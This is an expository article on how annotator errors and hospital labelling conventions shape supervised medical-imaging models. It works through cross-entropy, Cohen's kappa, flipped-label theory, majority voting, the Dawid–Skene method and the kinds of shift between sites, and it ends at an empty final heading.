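# How labelling errors and local labelling conventions are learned by supervised models and carried to new sites

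## Labels, annotators and what a supervised model learns

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called a model, learns from examples that already have answers. Each answer is a label, and the person or program that assigns it is an annotator. Developers usually use supervised learning to build software that finds tumours on scans or filters abusive comments. The labels, which developers often call "ground truth", come from people at a particular hospital or labelling firm who work with that place's instructions, equipment and habits. A model trained on these labels can learn those local features along with the intended task.

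Training goes roughly like this. Developers collect examples, say chest X-rays, each with a label of 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. The model takes in an image and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its probability that the label is 1. A formula called the loss turns the gap between p and the label into a penalty. For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

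Here y is the label. If y is 1, the penalty is 0.11 when the model outputs 0.9 and 2.30 when it outputs 0.1. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty, summed over 14 findings, to train on 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, a collection that many later studies rely on.

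If a model cannot tell 100 images apart and 70 of them are labelled "pneumonia", the output with the lowest total penalty is 0.7. If 90 of those patients had pneumonia and the annotators recognised only 70, the best output is still 0.7, because the loss compares the output only with the labels. The model therefore estimates P(label | input), the probability of the label given the image, whereas a doctor wants P(target state | input), the probability of the condition that the label should record. The two are equal only if, among images of each kind, the share with a positive label equals the share of patients who have the condition. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that a model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn outlines of brain tumours learns to replicate their way of outlining, not the true anatomy.

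### One chest X-ray on its way into a training set

Paying radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of images is expensive, so developers often extract labels from the reports that hospitals already hold. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from reports with labels from images for 500 Stanford studies. One radiologist had labelled the reports and five others had labelled the images. One of the 500 is an intensive care film on which most of the five saw an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

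Some information is lost before anyone reads a chest X-ray, because it flattens a three-dimensional chest into a two-dimensional image. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) paired 1,707 X-rays with CT scans, which show the chest in cross-section. Of 3,573 abnormalities on CT, they classed 1,592 (44.6%) as not apparent on the X-ray. That count depends partly on judgement, because the radiologists put every nodule under 6 mm into this class by rule, along with thin bands of collapsed lung. These two groups make up 62% of the class.

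A radiologist then reads the film, knowing why the ward asked for it. The report on the intensive care film mentions a patch at the base of the left lung that "could represent atelectasis versus consolidation", meaning collapsed lung or lung filled with fluid, but does not mention the heart. The radiologist who reviewed the case for Jain and colleagues attributed this to custom, because intensive care teams are not asking about an enlarged heart and radiologists there tend to leave it out unless it has changed.

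Radiology reports often leave out findings that are visible on the image. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had radiologists mark findings on images from the Stanford collection and then checked the original reports. The reports left out 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38.2%) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions, or fluid around the lung (11.3%). The counts are small, but the omission rate clearly differs between findings. Routine reports can also be very short, and some are wrong. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a Seoul emergency department where the median report was five words long. Three chest radiologists rated reports without knowing who or what had written them, and found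 an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of their ratings of the human-written ones.

Next, a program turns the report into labels. Irvin and colleagues' program searches only the report's closing summary, the "Impression", for phrases on a list that radiologists drew up. It marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the summary does not mention it. A finding that appears only in the body of the report is therefore left blank, and Jain and colleagues show a second film whose enlarged heart was missed for this reason. The labels also depend on small rules about wording. The program marked "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative until Irvin and colleagues added a rule to catch "cannot exclude" before the general rule for "exclude" applied. The program also makes plain mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial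 Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the same program labelled as pneumonia.

Under these rules, the intensive care film would get "uncertain" for atelectasis and consolidation, and a blank for cardiomegaly. Training needs ones and zeros, so someone has to convert the uncertain labels and blanks. Blanks usually become zeros, so the film enters the training set as an example of a normal-sized heart.

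There is no natural choice for how to count "uncertain" labels. In the Stanford training data, 2.44% of studies were positive for pneumonia and 8.34% were uncertain, so counting uncertain as present rather than absent raises the positive share to 10.78% without anyone rereading an image. Irvin and colleagues found that counting uncertain as present gave a better model for atelectasis than counting it as absent, but a worse one for consolidation. They tested on only 200 studies, however, and the margins of error overlap. The choice does not always matter. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted labels from reports on arm X-rays, and the image models trained on those labels performed about equally well under either rule.

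Language models reduce the need for hand-written phrase lists, but the labels still depend on conventions. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,446 chest CT reports, with a prompt instructing it to treat unmentioned findings as absent and uncertain ones as present.

### Four sources of disagreement

Another annotator might have labelled the same film differently, and the remedy depends on the reason. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from survey research that separates the difficulty of the case, the annotator's temporary state, the annotator's lasting tendencies and differences over what the right answer means.

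Labels can differ because some annotators have less information about the case. The writer of one Stanford report knew the patient's recent history and recorded "decreased pulmonary edema", meaning less fluid in the lungs than before. The radiologists who saw only the new image marked no edema. They were not careless, and seeing the earlier image might have helped them, though more training would not have.

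Some labelling errors are lapses, in which a tired or distracted person gives an answer they would not give again. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a test in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal CT scans without seeing the original reports. Their new readings differed in a major way from colleagues' reports in 26% of cases, and from their own earlier reports in 32%. Inattention does not explain all of these differences, because even an attentive radiologist can read a borderline scan differently the second time.

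Annotators can have stable personal tendencies, which Chew and colleagues illustrate with two people judging whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. The one with medical knowledge answers "true" both times, and the other answers "false" both times. Asking the same person twice exposes lapses but misses these tendencies, because consistent answers look like reliability.

The largest disagreement in the 500 Stanford studies concerned "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a broad category that includes an enlarged heart. In 223 studies, the image label was positive and the report label was negative. Jain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the labelling instructions. The radiologist who labelled reports was told to mark only the most specific finding and leave the broader category blank, while those who labelled images were told to judge every category separately, so their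 labels could differ even when everyone followed the instructions.

These sources also differ in size. Chew and colleagues fitted their scheme to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Error varied most between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). Labels were counted as errors if they departed from the consensus, so a mistake made by all four annotators would count as correct.

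### Kappa, and why agreement does not show correctness

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets it out, the formula is

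κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. Suppose two readers look at the same 100 X-rays for pneumonia:

| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: pneumonia** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
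| **Reader A: no pneumonia** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 10 + 75 images, so Po is 0.85. Pe is the agreement expected if each reader gave the same number of yes and no answers as before, but at random. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this the "always guess" model. Both would answer yes on 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the images and no on 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so Pe is 0.71. Kappa is then 0.14 / 0.29, or 0.48. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale on which this is "weak" agreement and "strong" agreement begins at 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to several annotators.

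Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. If the readers had the same 15 disagreements but agreed on 40 cases of pneumonia and 45 clear films, observed agreement would still be 0.85, but kappa would rise to 0.70. A difference in kappa between two hospitals may therefore reflect how common the condition is among their patients more than how consistently their readers label films.

Jain and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.312 to 0.430 between report labels and image labels over eight findings, depending on how they counted the uncertain reports. Kappa was highest for tubes and other devices (0.737). Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.085 among clinical annotators identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports.

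A low kappa proves that somebody is wrong or that the annotators are using different definitions, but a high kappa doesn't prove that they are right. Suppose CT later shows pneumonia in 12 of the 75 patients whom both readers called clear. The table would not change, and kappa would stay at 0.48. Brady recounts an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching a scan for lung nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla inserted into it, so a majority vote would have missed it. Two reports can also match because the second radiologist relied on the first report, in which case they amount to one opinion. One US Army medical centre reviewed 1,269 errors and found that 6% arose because the radiologist had relied uncritically on the previous report.

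### Scoring a model against a reference standard

Researchers test a model by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, the set of labels that they have agreed to treat as correct. If reader A's answers in the table were a model's and reader B's labels were the reference standard, the model's sensitivity, the share of reference positives that it flags, would be 10 of 15, or 67%. Its specificity, the share of reference negatives that it leaves unflagged, would be 75 of 85, or 88%. With the roles reversed, the same 100 pairs of answers would give a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 94%.

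What a score means depends on the reference standard. Irvin and colleagues reported that their model outperformed three radiologists on three findings. The reference was the consensus of five other radiologists looking at the images, so the result means that the model came closer to that consensus than the three did. CT is a stricter standard. *Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* cites a study of 3,423 emergency patients in which X-ray readings caught only 44% of the lung opacities that CT showed. A model that reproduced those readings exactly would have a sensitivity of 100% against the readings and 44% against CT. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues measured sensitivity only on abnormalities that they judged visible on the X-ray. That is a fair test of the software, but it does not show how many sick patients the software would miss.

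What annotators know about a case also affects how they label it. Brady lists a study in which radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know about the diagnosis and in 75% when they did.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a cut-off, the value of p above which the software raises a flag. The most widely reported score, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require one. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Since only the order counts, halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a hospital that had fixed its cut-off at 0.5 would then miss patients. Rafferty and Rajan object to relying on the AUC because it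 does not show how a model trades missed cases against false alarms. Missing a pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

### Three ways in which sites differ

External validation means testing a model on data from a site that supplied none of its training data. Scores often fall in these tests, and Castro and colleagues name the possible causes, of which three matter most here. Annotation shift is a difference in how annotators label the same condition, as when one hospital's radiologists mention every enlarged heart and another's do not. Acquisition shift is a difference in how the data are recorded, such as a different scanner or imaging protocol. Prevalence shift is a difference in how common the condition is, as between an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic.

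## Theory: which labelling errors average out and which are learned

Some labelling errors obscure the pattern a model should learn without changing it, and with enough data the model still learns the pattern. Other errors change the pattern itself, and more data only makes the model better at reproducing them. The direction of the errors and the cases they affect therefore matter more than how often annotators make them.

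### A measurement model of labelling

Chew and colleagues turn their scheme for the sources of disagreement into an equation. When annotator i labels case j on occasion t, the log-odds of a correct label (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the true answer, βⱼ for the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ for situational noise. Terms that add on the log-odds scale multiply the odds, so the effects of a hard case and an error-prone annotator on the odds of an error are multiplied together. In the sentence-pair data, a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of typical pairs. The estimate rises to 32% for a pair one standard deviation harder than average, and to 38% if the annotator is also one standard deviation more error-prone.

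A shared blind spot belongs to βⱼ because the same case misleads every annotator, so adding annotators does not reduce the error. A personal habit, such as calling every borderline film normal, belongs to ρᵢ and averages out when a dataset combines annotators whose habits differ. Fatigue belongs to σᵢⱼₜ and averages out over repeated labelling only if tired people err in both directions. If tired radiologists mostly miss findings, their errors do not cancel.

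A hospital's labelling convention has no separate term. When all the annotators follow the convention, it shifts all their labels in the same way, and nothing in that hospital's data separates this shift from the true answer μⱼ.

The estimate of situational noise deserves little weight, because no annotator labelled the same sentence pair twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label in two ways, first by whether it matched the consensus and then by also considering whether the annotator's explanation made sense, and treated the two scores as if they came from separate occasions. Their evidence on difficulty is stronger. Sentence length and word overlap barely predicted errors, while the estimated error rate was about 6% for unambiguous pairs and about 35% for ambiguous ones. But this result is partly circular, because they classed a pair as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted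 more than one answer for it.

### One shared truth or several

The equation assumes that each case has one right answer. In a task such as judging offensiveness, two people may disagree without either being mistaken, because they apply different standards. Chew and colleagues therefore also allow each annotator a personal truth, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a lasting difference in how annotator i understands case j.

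They can compare the two views because the same four annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, two months after labelling, without knowing who had written them. If an "error" means rejecting one's own earlier explanation, the differences between annotators become large (a standard deviation of 1.19) and those between sentence pairs almost vanish (0.05). Ambiguous pairs, which had raised the odds of departing from the consensus ninefold, lower the odds of this kind of error by about a third. Annotators mostly stood by their readings of ambiguous pairs, even when others disagreed.

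Chew and colleagues also propose a test based on who accepts whose labels. If there is one shared truth, acceptance should depend mainly on the sentence pair, because some pairs confuse everybody. If each person has their own truth, acceptance should depend mainly on who wrote the label and on the match between writer and judge, because some people would regularly accept each other's reasoning. Over 7,710 judgements, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between sentence pairs, 0.23 between writer–judge combinations and 0.02 between writers.

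This result is mixed by their own criterion. They favour individual truths, but the largest figure measures only how much judges differ in strictness, and sentence pairs account for four times as much variance as writer–judge combinations. They also caution that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

The mathematics of label errors needs a single true answer. That is a reasonable assumption for pneumonia and a weaker one for offensiveness.

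### What flipped labels do to a classifier

Take all the X-rays that look alike to a model, and let q be the share of these patients who have pneumonia. Annotators miss a share a of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly give a positive label to a share b of those without it. The positive labels then come from the sick patients whom the annotators caught, (1 − a)q, and the healthy patients whom they mislabelled, b(1 − q). Together they make up a share p of all the labels:

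p = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)q + b

The model learns p, but a doctor wants q. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which a and b can differ from case to case, provided that a + b is below 1. When a + b is exactly 1, the labels carry no information about the condition.

Suppose annotators err equally often in both directions, with a = b = 0.2. Then p = 0.6q + 0.2. A patient with a true probability of 0.9 gets an output of 0.74, and one with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.26. A patient at 0.5 still gets 0.5, so the boundary does not move. Such random errors average out in the sense that, with enough data, the model sorts patients at the 0.5 cut-off as it would have with perfect labels.

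Now suppose that annotators miss 30% of pneumonias and never label pneumonia where there is none, so a = 0.3 and b = 0. Then p = 0.7q, and the output reaches 0.5 only when the true probability is at least 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. For a patient with a 65% chance of pneumonia, the output is 0.46 and the patient is not flagged. Training on ten times as many X-rays labelled the same way would give a more precise estimate of 0.7q, but the output for this patient would still be 0.46.

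In both examples p rises whenever q rises, so patients keep their order and the moved boundary does not change the AUC against the true condition. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35 would correct the second model, but choosing 0.35 requires knowing a, which developers cannot work out from the labels alone. If 35% of the labels are positive, 35% of the patients may be ill and the annotators perfect, or 50% may be ill and the annotators may miss 30% of them. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, describe the same ambiguity when developers check a model's probabilities. If there are more positive labels than the model predicts, its probabilities may be too low or the annotator may tend to label cases positive.

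Menon and colleagues prove that balanced errors shift every cut-off except 0.5. For example, doctors who fear missing a pneumonia may want to flag any patient whose true probability is at least 0.1. With a = b = 0.2, the model's output never falls below 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.1 would flag every patient. The right cut-off would be 0.26.

Their results also assume a model flexible enough to represent any pattern. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that simple linear models trained with common loss functions can do little better than random guessing, even when the errors are perfectly balanced.

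### Errors that follow recognisable features

Annotators rarely err at the same rate on every kind of case. For example, intensive care reports tend to leave out an enlarged heart. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports omit 60% of enlarged hearts on bedside films and 10% on films from the X-ray department, and never mention one that is not there. Then p is 0.4q on bedside films and 0.9q on the others. Tubes and the patient's position make a bedside film easy to recognise. The total penalty is lowest if the model applies the right discount to each kind of film, so the omissions become part of the rule it learns.

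| Labelling errors | Output for true probability q | True probability at which the output reaches 0.5 | Ranking of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: a = b = 0.2 | 0.6q + 0.2 | 0.50 | Correct |
| One-sided: a = 0.3, b = 0 | 0.7q | 0.71 | Correct |
| One-sided, bedside films: a = 0.6, b = 0 | 0.4q | Never | Wrong across the two kinds of film |
| One-sided, department films: a = 0.1, b = 0 | 0.9q | 0.56 | Wrong across the two kinds of film |

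At a cut-off of 0.5, this model never flags an enlarged heart on a bedside film. It also ranks patients wrongly, giving 0.36 to a bedside patient with a 90% chance of an enlarged heart and 0.45 to a department patient with a 50% chance. If the test labels come from the same kind of report, the model will still score well, because no other model could predict those labels better.

Errors that depend on the case are not always this harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 boundary stays in place if, on every case, annotators are equally likely to err in either direction and do so less than half the time. The error rate can still vary between cases, for example from 2% on clear films to 45% on murky ones. The ranking of cases also stays the same if errors are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as cases become clearer, subject to a condition on how the two error rates differ.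 Difficulty alone therefore does little lasting harm, but a model learns the wrong rule when annotators favour one answer on a kind of case it can recognise.

### Memorised labels and new predictions

So far we have assumed unlimited training data. Real training sets are finite, and large models can reproduce every label in them, including the wrong ones. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows that some models that memorise their annotators' mistakes repeat them on new patients, while others hardly do.

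Nikolaou distinguishes between the information about the training labels that someone could read out of a trained model (storage) and the influence of the particular training sample on the model's predictions for new inputs (expression). To measure expression, Nikolaou retrains a model many times on fresh samples and records its prediction for the same new input each time. The expressed information is 0 bits if the prediction is always the same and 1 bit if the predictions are split evenly between two labels.

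The running example is an artificial task. Each input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. The correct label is 1 if the number is 4 or more, but labels are wrong 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% of the time for odd ones, or 15% overall. Five models trained on 4,096 examples reproduced 99.9% of the labels. (The rest were mostly identical inputs with conflicting labels, which no model can fit.) A model that fits every label stores all of the label noise, which is 0.595 bits per example, or about 2,437 bits in total. The models' predictions on new inputs were very different:

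| Model | Expressed information (bits) | Errors beyond the unavoidable 15% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 |

Here 15% is unavoidable because the test labels also contain errors. The nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the most similar training example, so it repeats any mistake in that label. Memorise-and-smooth, which Nikolaou built to make the point, keeps a table of all the training labels but uses it only for inputs from the training set. For a new input it takes the most common label among training examples with the same number, which a few wrong labels barely affect. A random forest does something similar by averaging many decision trees, each of which has memorised different examples.

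Adding training data can make a model worse. In Nikolaou's experiments, the avoidable errors of a small neural network that fitted every label rose from 5.1 to 7.5 percentage points as its training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples. The experiments used only small networks and at most a few thousand examples, so they do not show how large networks behave.

Averaging over separately trained copies of a model removes errors that differ from one training sample to the next. Using images of handwritten digits, Nikolaou trained 12 copies of each model on random halves of the data, with new label errors for each copy. The copies' majority vote beat a single copy by 2.7 percentage points when there were no added errors, and by 15.0 points when 30% of the labels were wrong.

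Averaging does not correct errors that favour one answer. Nikolaou derives the same shifted boundary, (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b), for every model that learns the labels well, whether it is a forest or a neural network. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, the boundary is again 0.71. The candidate models therefore agree with one another and are wrong about the same patients. Validating on held-back labels cannot reveal the problem if the same annotators produced them.

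One-sided errors also make it harder to choose between models. Nikolaou used several methods to select from six models on 15 datasets and compared each selected model with the one that was most accurate on correct labels. Models selected by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, were 0.36 percentage points less accurate than the best model under balanced errors and 1.00 points less accurate when errors affected one class more than the other. Selecting the model with the least expressed information, which needs no validation labels, gave gaps of 0.22 and 1.21 points.

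### What a majority vote can remove

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three annotators each err independently on 20% of cases, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err (probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (probability 0.2³ = 0.008). The error rate therefore falls from 20% to 10.4%.

Now let half of each annotator's errors fall on the same 10% of cases for everyone. Each annotator is still wrong 20% of the time. On the shared cases all three are wrong, and so is the majority. On the other 90% of cases each annotator errs at a rate of 0.10 / 0.90, or 11.1%, and the majority errs at a rate of 3.4%. Overall the majority is wrong on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.034 of the cases, or about 13%. More annotators can only reduce the part that they do not share:

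| Number of annotators | Majority error if all errors are independent | Majority error if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

The error rate never drops below 10%. Shared errors also undermine the common practice of cleaning data by keeping only the cases on which all annotators agree. This works very well with three independent annotators, because only 1.5% of the unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 20% of the majority labels in split votes. With the shared errors, 13.8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, compared with 11.1% of the majority labels in split votes, so discarding the disputed cases would leave a slightly worse set of labels.

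Hanada and Futami also conclude that, when checking a model's probabilities, adding cases or taking a majority vote does not necessarily remove the bias. Majority voting also gave disappointing results when Sylolypavan and colleagues tried it with intensive-care consultants.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together, without having any true labels to start from. For yes-or-no labels it works like this:

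1. Make a first guess at the probability that each case is positive, for example the share of annotators who called it positive.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common the condition is and how often each annotator misses it or sees it where it is absent.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

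*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models. The method started from 400 human labels instead of a vote and ran for up to 100 rounds, stopping earlier if a round improved the fit by less than one part in a million.

Step 3 is the most important, and it can overrule a majority vote. Suppose that 30% of patients have pneumonia. Reader A misses 5% of pneumonias, readers B and C each miss 40%, and all three give false alarms on 5% of healthy patients. For one patient, A says pneumonia, and B and C say no. The chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if the patient is healthy. After weighting by 30% and 70%, the probability of pneumonia is 59%, despite the two-to-one vote against it, because B and C miss so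 many cases that a "no" from either is weak evidence.

Dawid–Skene can therefore correct individual annotators' habits, including one-sided ones, that majority voting would leave in the labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated groups of three annotators who were more likely to miss a positive than to mark a negative as positive. Majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.1%.

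The method can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers because it assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. If that holds, only the truth can make annotators agree more often than chance would. Hanada and Futami set out the method's other requirements. Usually there must be at least three annotators whose answers carry some information, although two can be enough if the cases fall into two groups and the condition is more common in one than in the other. Someone must also specify which way round the labels go, for instance by assuming that a particular annotator says "positive" more often for true positives than for true negatives. Otherwise, the data would fit equally well with every true answer reversed.

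When annotators tend to make the same errors, they violate Dawid–Skene's assumption that errors are independent, and the method then treats shared errors as correct labels. Suppose that, for the three annotators who share half their errors, half the cases are positive and errors are equally common in both directions. Dawid–Skene would estimate each annotator's error rate at 9.9%, when it is 20%. It would estimate the error rate of the combined labels at 2.7%, when it is 13.1%, and the chance that a unanimous answer is right at 99.9%, when it is 86%. These estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every possible combination of votes, so no analysis of the votes alone could reveal the mistake.

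Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this failure in language models that judge other models' answers. These judges share training data, designs and prompts, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In one example with three annotators, a method that assumes their errors are independent chooses the wrong label with near certainty, even when given each annotator's correct error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the extra error from assuming independence need not disappear as the number of judges grows, even if every judge does better than chance. Radiologists who trained in the same department and follow the same instructions have similar reasons to make the same mistakes.

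Their remedy is to model which judges tend to agree and to discount that agreement. This helps if some judges are near-copies of others, or if the pattern of agreement differs between positive and negative cases. It cannot help in the example with three annotators, because a unanimous mistake looks exactly like a unanimous correct answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension of Dawid–Skene that estimates how difficult each case is. This does not help either, because a case that fools every competent annotator looks like an easy case with the opposite answer.

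Dawid–Skene also assumes that each case has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where people can reasonably disagree. The method treated the minority's view as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". Labelling conventions can cause the same problem. If a dataset combines annotators from a large hospital and a small one, the method may record the small hospital's convention as a high error rate. If all the annotators come from one hospital, every vote reflects its convention and the method counts that convention as the truth.

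## Theory: what changes when a model moves to a new site

A model that has learned one hospital's labelling convention keeps applying it at the next hospital. If its outputs disagree with the labels there, the cause may be differences in the convention, the scanner or the mix of patients, and each needs a different remedy. Castro and colleagues separate these possibilities by working out the causal relationships, starting with the one between the image and its label.

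### Does the image cause the label?

Castro and colleagues test whether an image causes its label by imagining that someone edits the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label. A dermatologist who calls a mole "suspicious" after looking at a photograph might answer differently if someone had darkened the photograph. Castro and colleagues call predicting this kind of label a causal task, because the model predicts an effect from its cause. A biopsy result for the same mole would not change, because the pathologist examines tissue and not the photograph. The biopsy result stands in for the disease, which causes the mole's appearance. Predicting it is an anticausal task, because the model works backwards from the image to the disease that produced it.

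Hand-drawn outlines are a clear case of an image causing a label. When radiotherapy is planned for prostate cancer, the patient's anatomy shapes the MRI scan, and a specialist traces the tumour on the scan by following the team's rules. If one team traces the visible edge of a spherical tumour 20 mm across and another adds a 2 mm margin on every side, the second team's outline encloses 73% more volume. A model trained on the second team's outlines would learn to add the margin too.

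Collecting more scans without outlines would not solve this. Unlabelled scans show what prostates look like but not where this team draws the outline, so Castro and colleagues argue that a model can learn little about outlining from them. Unlabelled images are more likely to help when the disease causes the image, because images of sick and healthy patients may then fall into separate groups. The argument is theoretical, and in 2020 Castro and colleagues knew of no study that had tested it systematically on medical images.

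It is sometimes unclear whether a label comes from the image or reflects the disease itself. A label extracted from a radiology report seems to come from the image, but the radiologist may have relied more on a blood test. An expert's visual diagnosis may match the biopsy so often that it could be treated as a label of the disease. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single right answer, and ask researchers to state which assumption they have made. Biopsy labels also have a drawback, because doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent moles in general.

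### Five ways in which sites can differ

Castro and colleagues add a third element to the image and the label, the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. This lets them add population shift and manifestation shift to prevalence, acquisition and annotation shift, according to which link in the chain changes between sites:

| Shift | What differs between the sites | Example | Remedy |
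|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients' anatomy, in tasks where the image causes the label | Older patients | Often none, if the training data include similar patients |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is, in tasks where the condition causes the image | A screening clinic and a cancer ward | Reweighting the training data |
| Manifestation | How the condition appears in the body | Later referral, so more advanced disease | None without strong assumptions |
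| Acquisition | How the image records the anatomy | Another scanner | Making the images more alike |
| Annotation | How annotators label the same image | Another grading scale | Relabelling |

Population shift and prevalence shift both change the mix of patients, but they affect a model differently. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it. If half of all patients at the first site have the disease, a patient there with the shadow has an 80% chance of having the disease. If only a tenth have it at the second site, the chance there is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so a model trained at the first site will be far too confident that patients with the shadow have the disease. Developers who know the new prevalence can correct this by weighting sick patients in the training data by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.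 An outlining model needs no such correction, because a specialist following the same rules would outline a given scan the same way at either site.

No comparable formula corrects for annotation shift. If developers don't know how the labelling rules differ, the only clear solution Castro and colleagues see is to agree on a common standard and relabel at least some of the data, which is slow. The shift can also happen over time within one hospital. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose official definition changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. Another of its examples is COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

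Real sites usually differ in several ways at once. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) combines brain scans of multiple sclerosis patients from six cities in four countries. The centres differ in scanner model, magnet strength, image resolution and annotation guidelines, so a drop in a model's score from one centre to another has at least four possible explanations. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found all five of Castro and colleagues' shifts relevant to its three sources of mammograms. The share of malignant cases ranged from 27 of 103 at one source to 447 of 449 at another.

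When shifts coincide, a model can also learn a false connection between them. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used on ordinary hospital scans of older men. Because scan quality is correlated with age in these data, and age with cancer, the model may use scan quality to predict cancer risk.

### Two hospitals with different cut-offs

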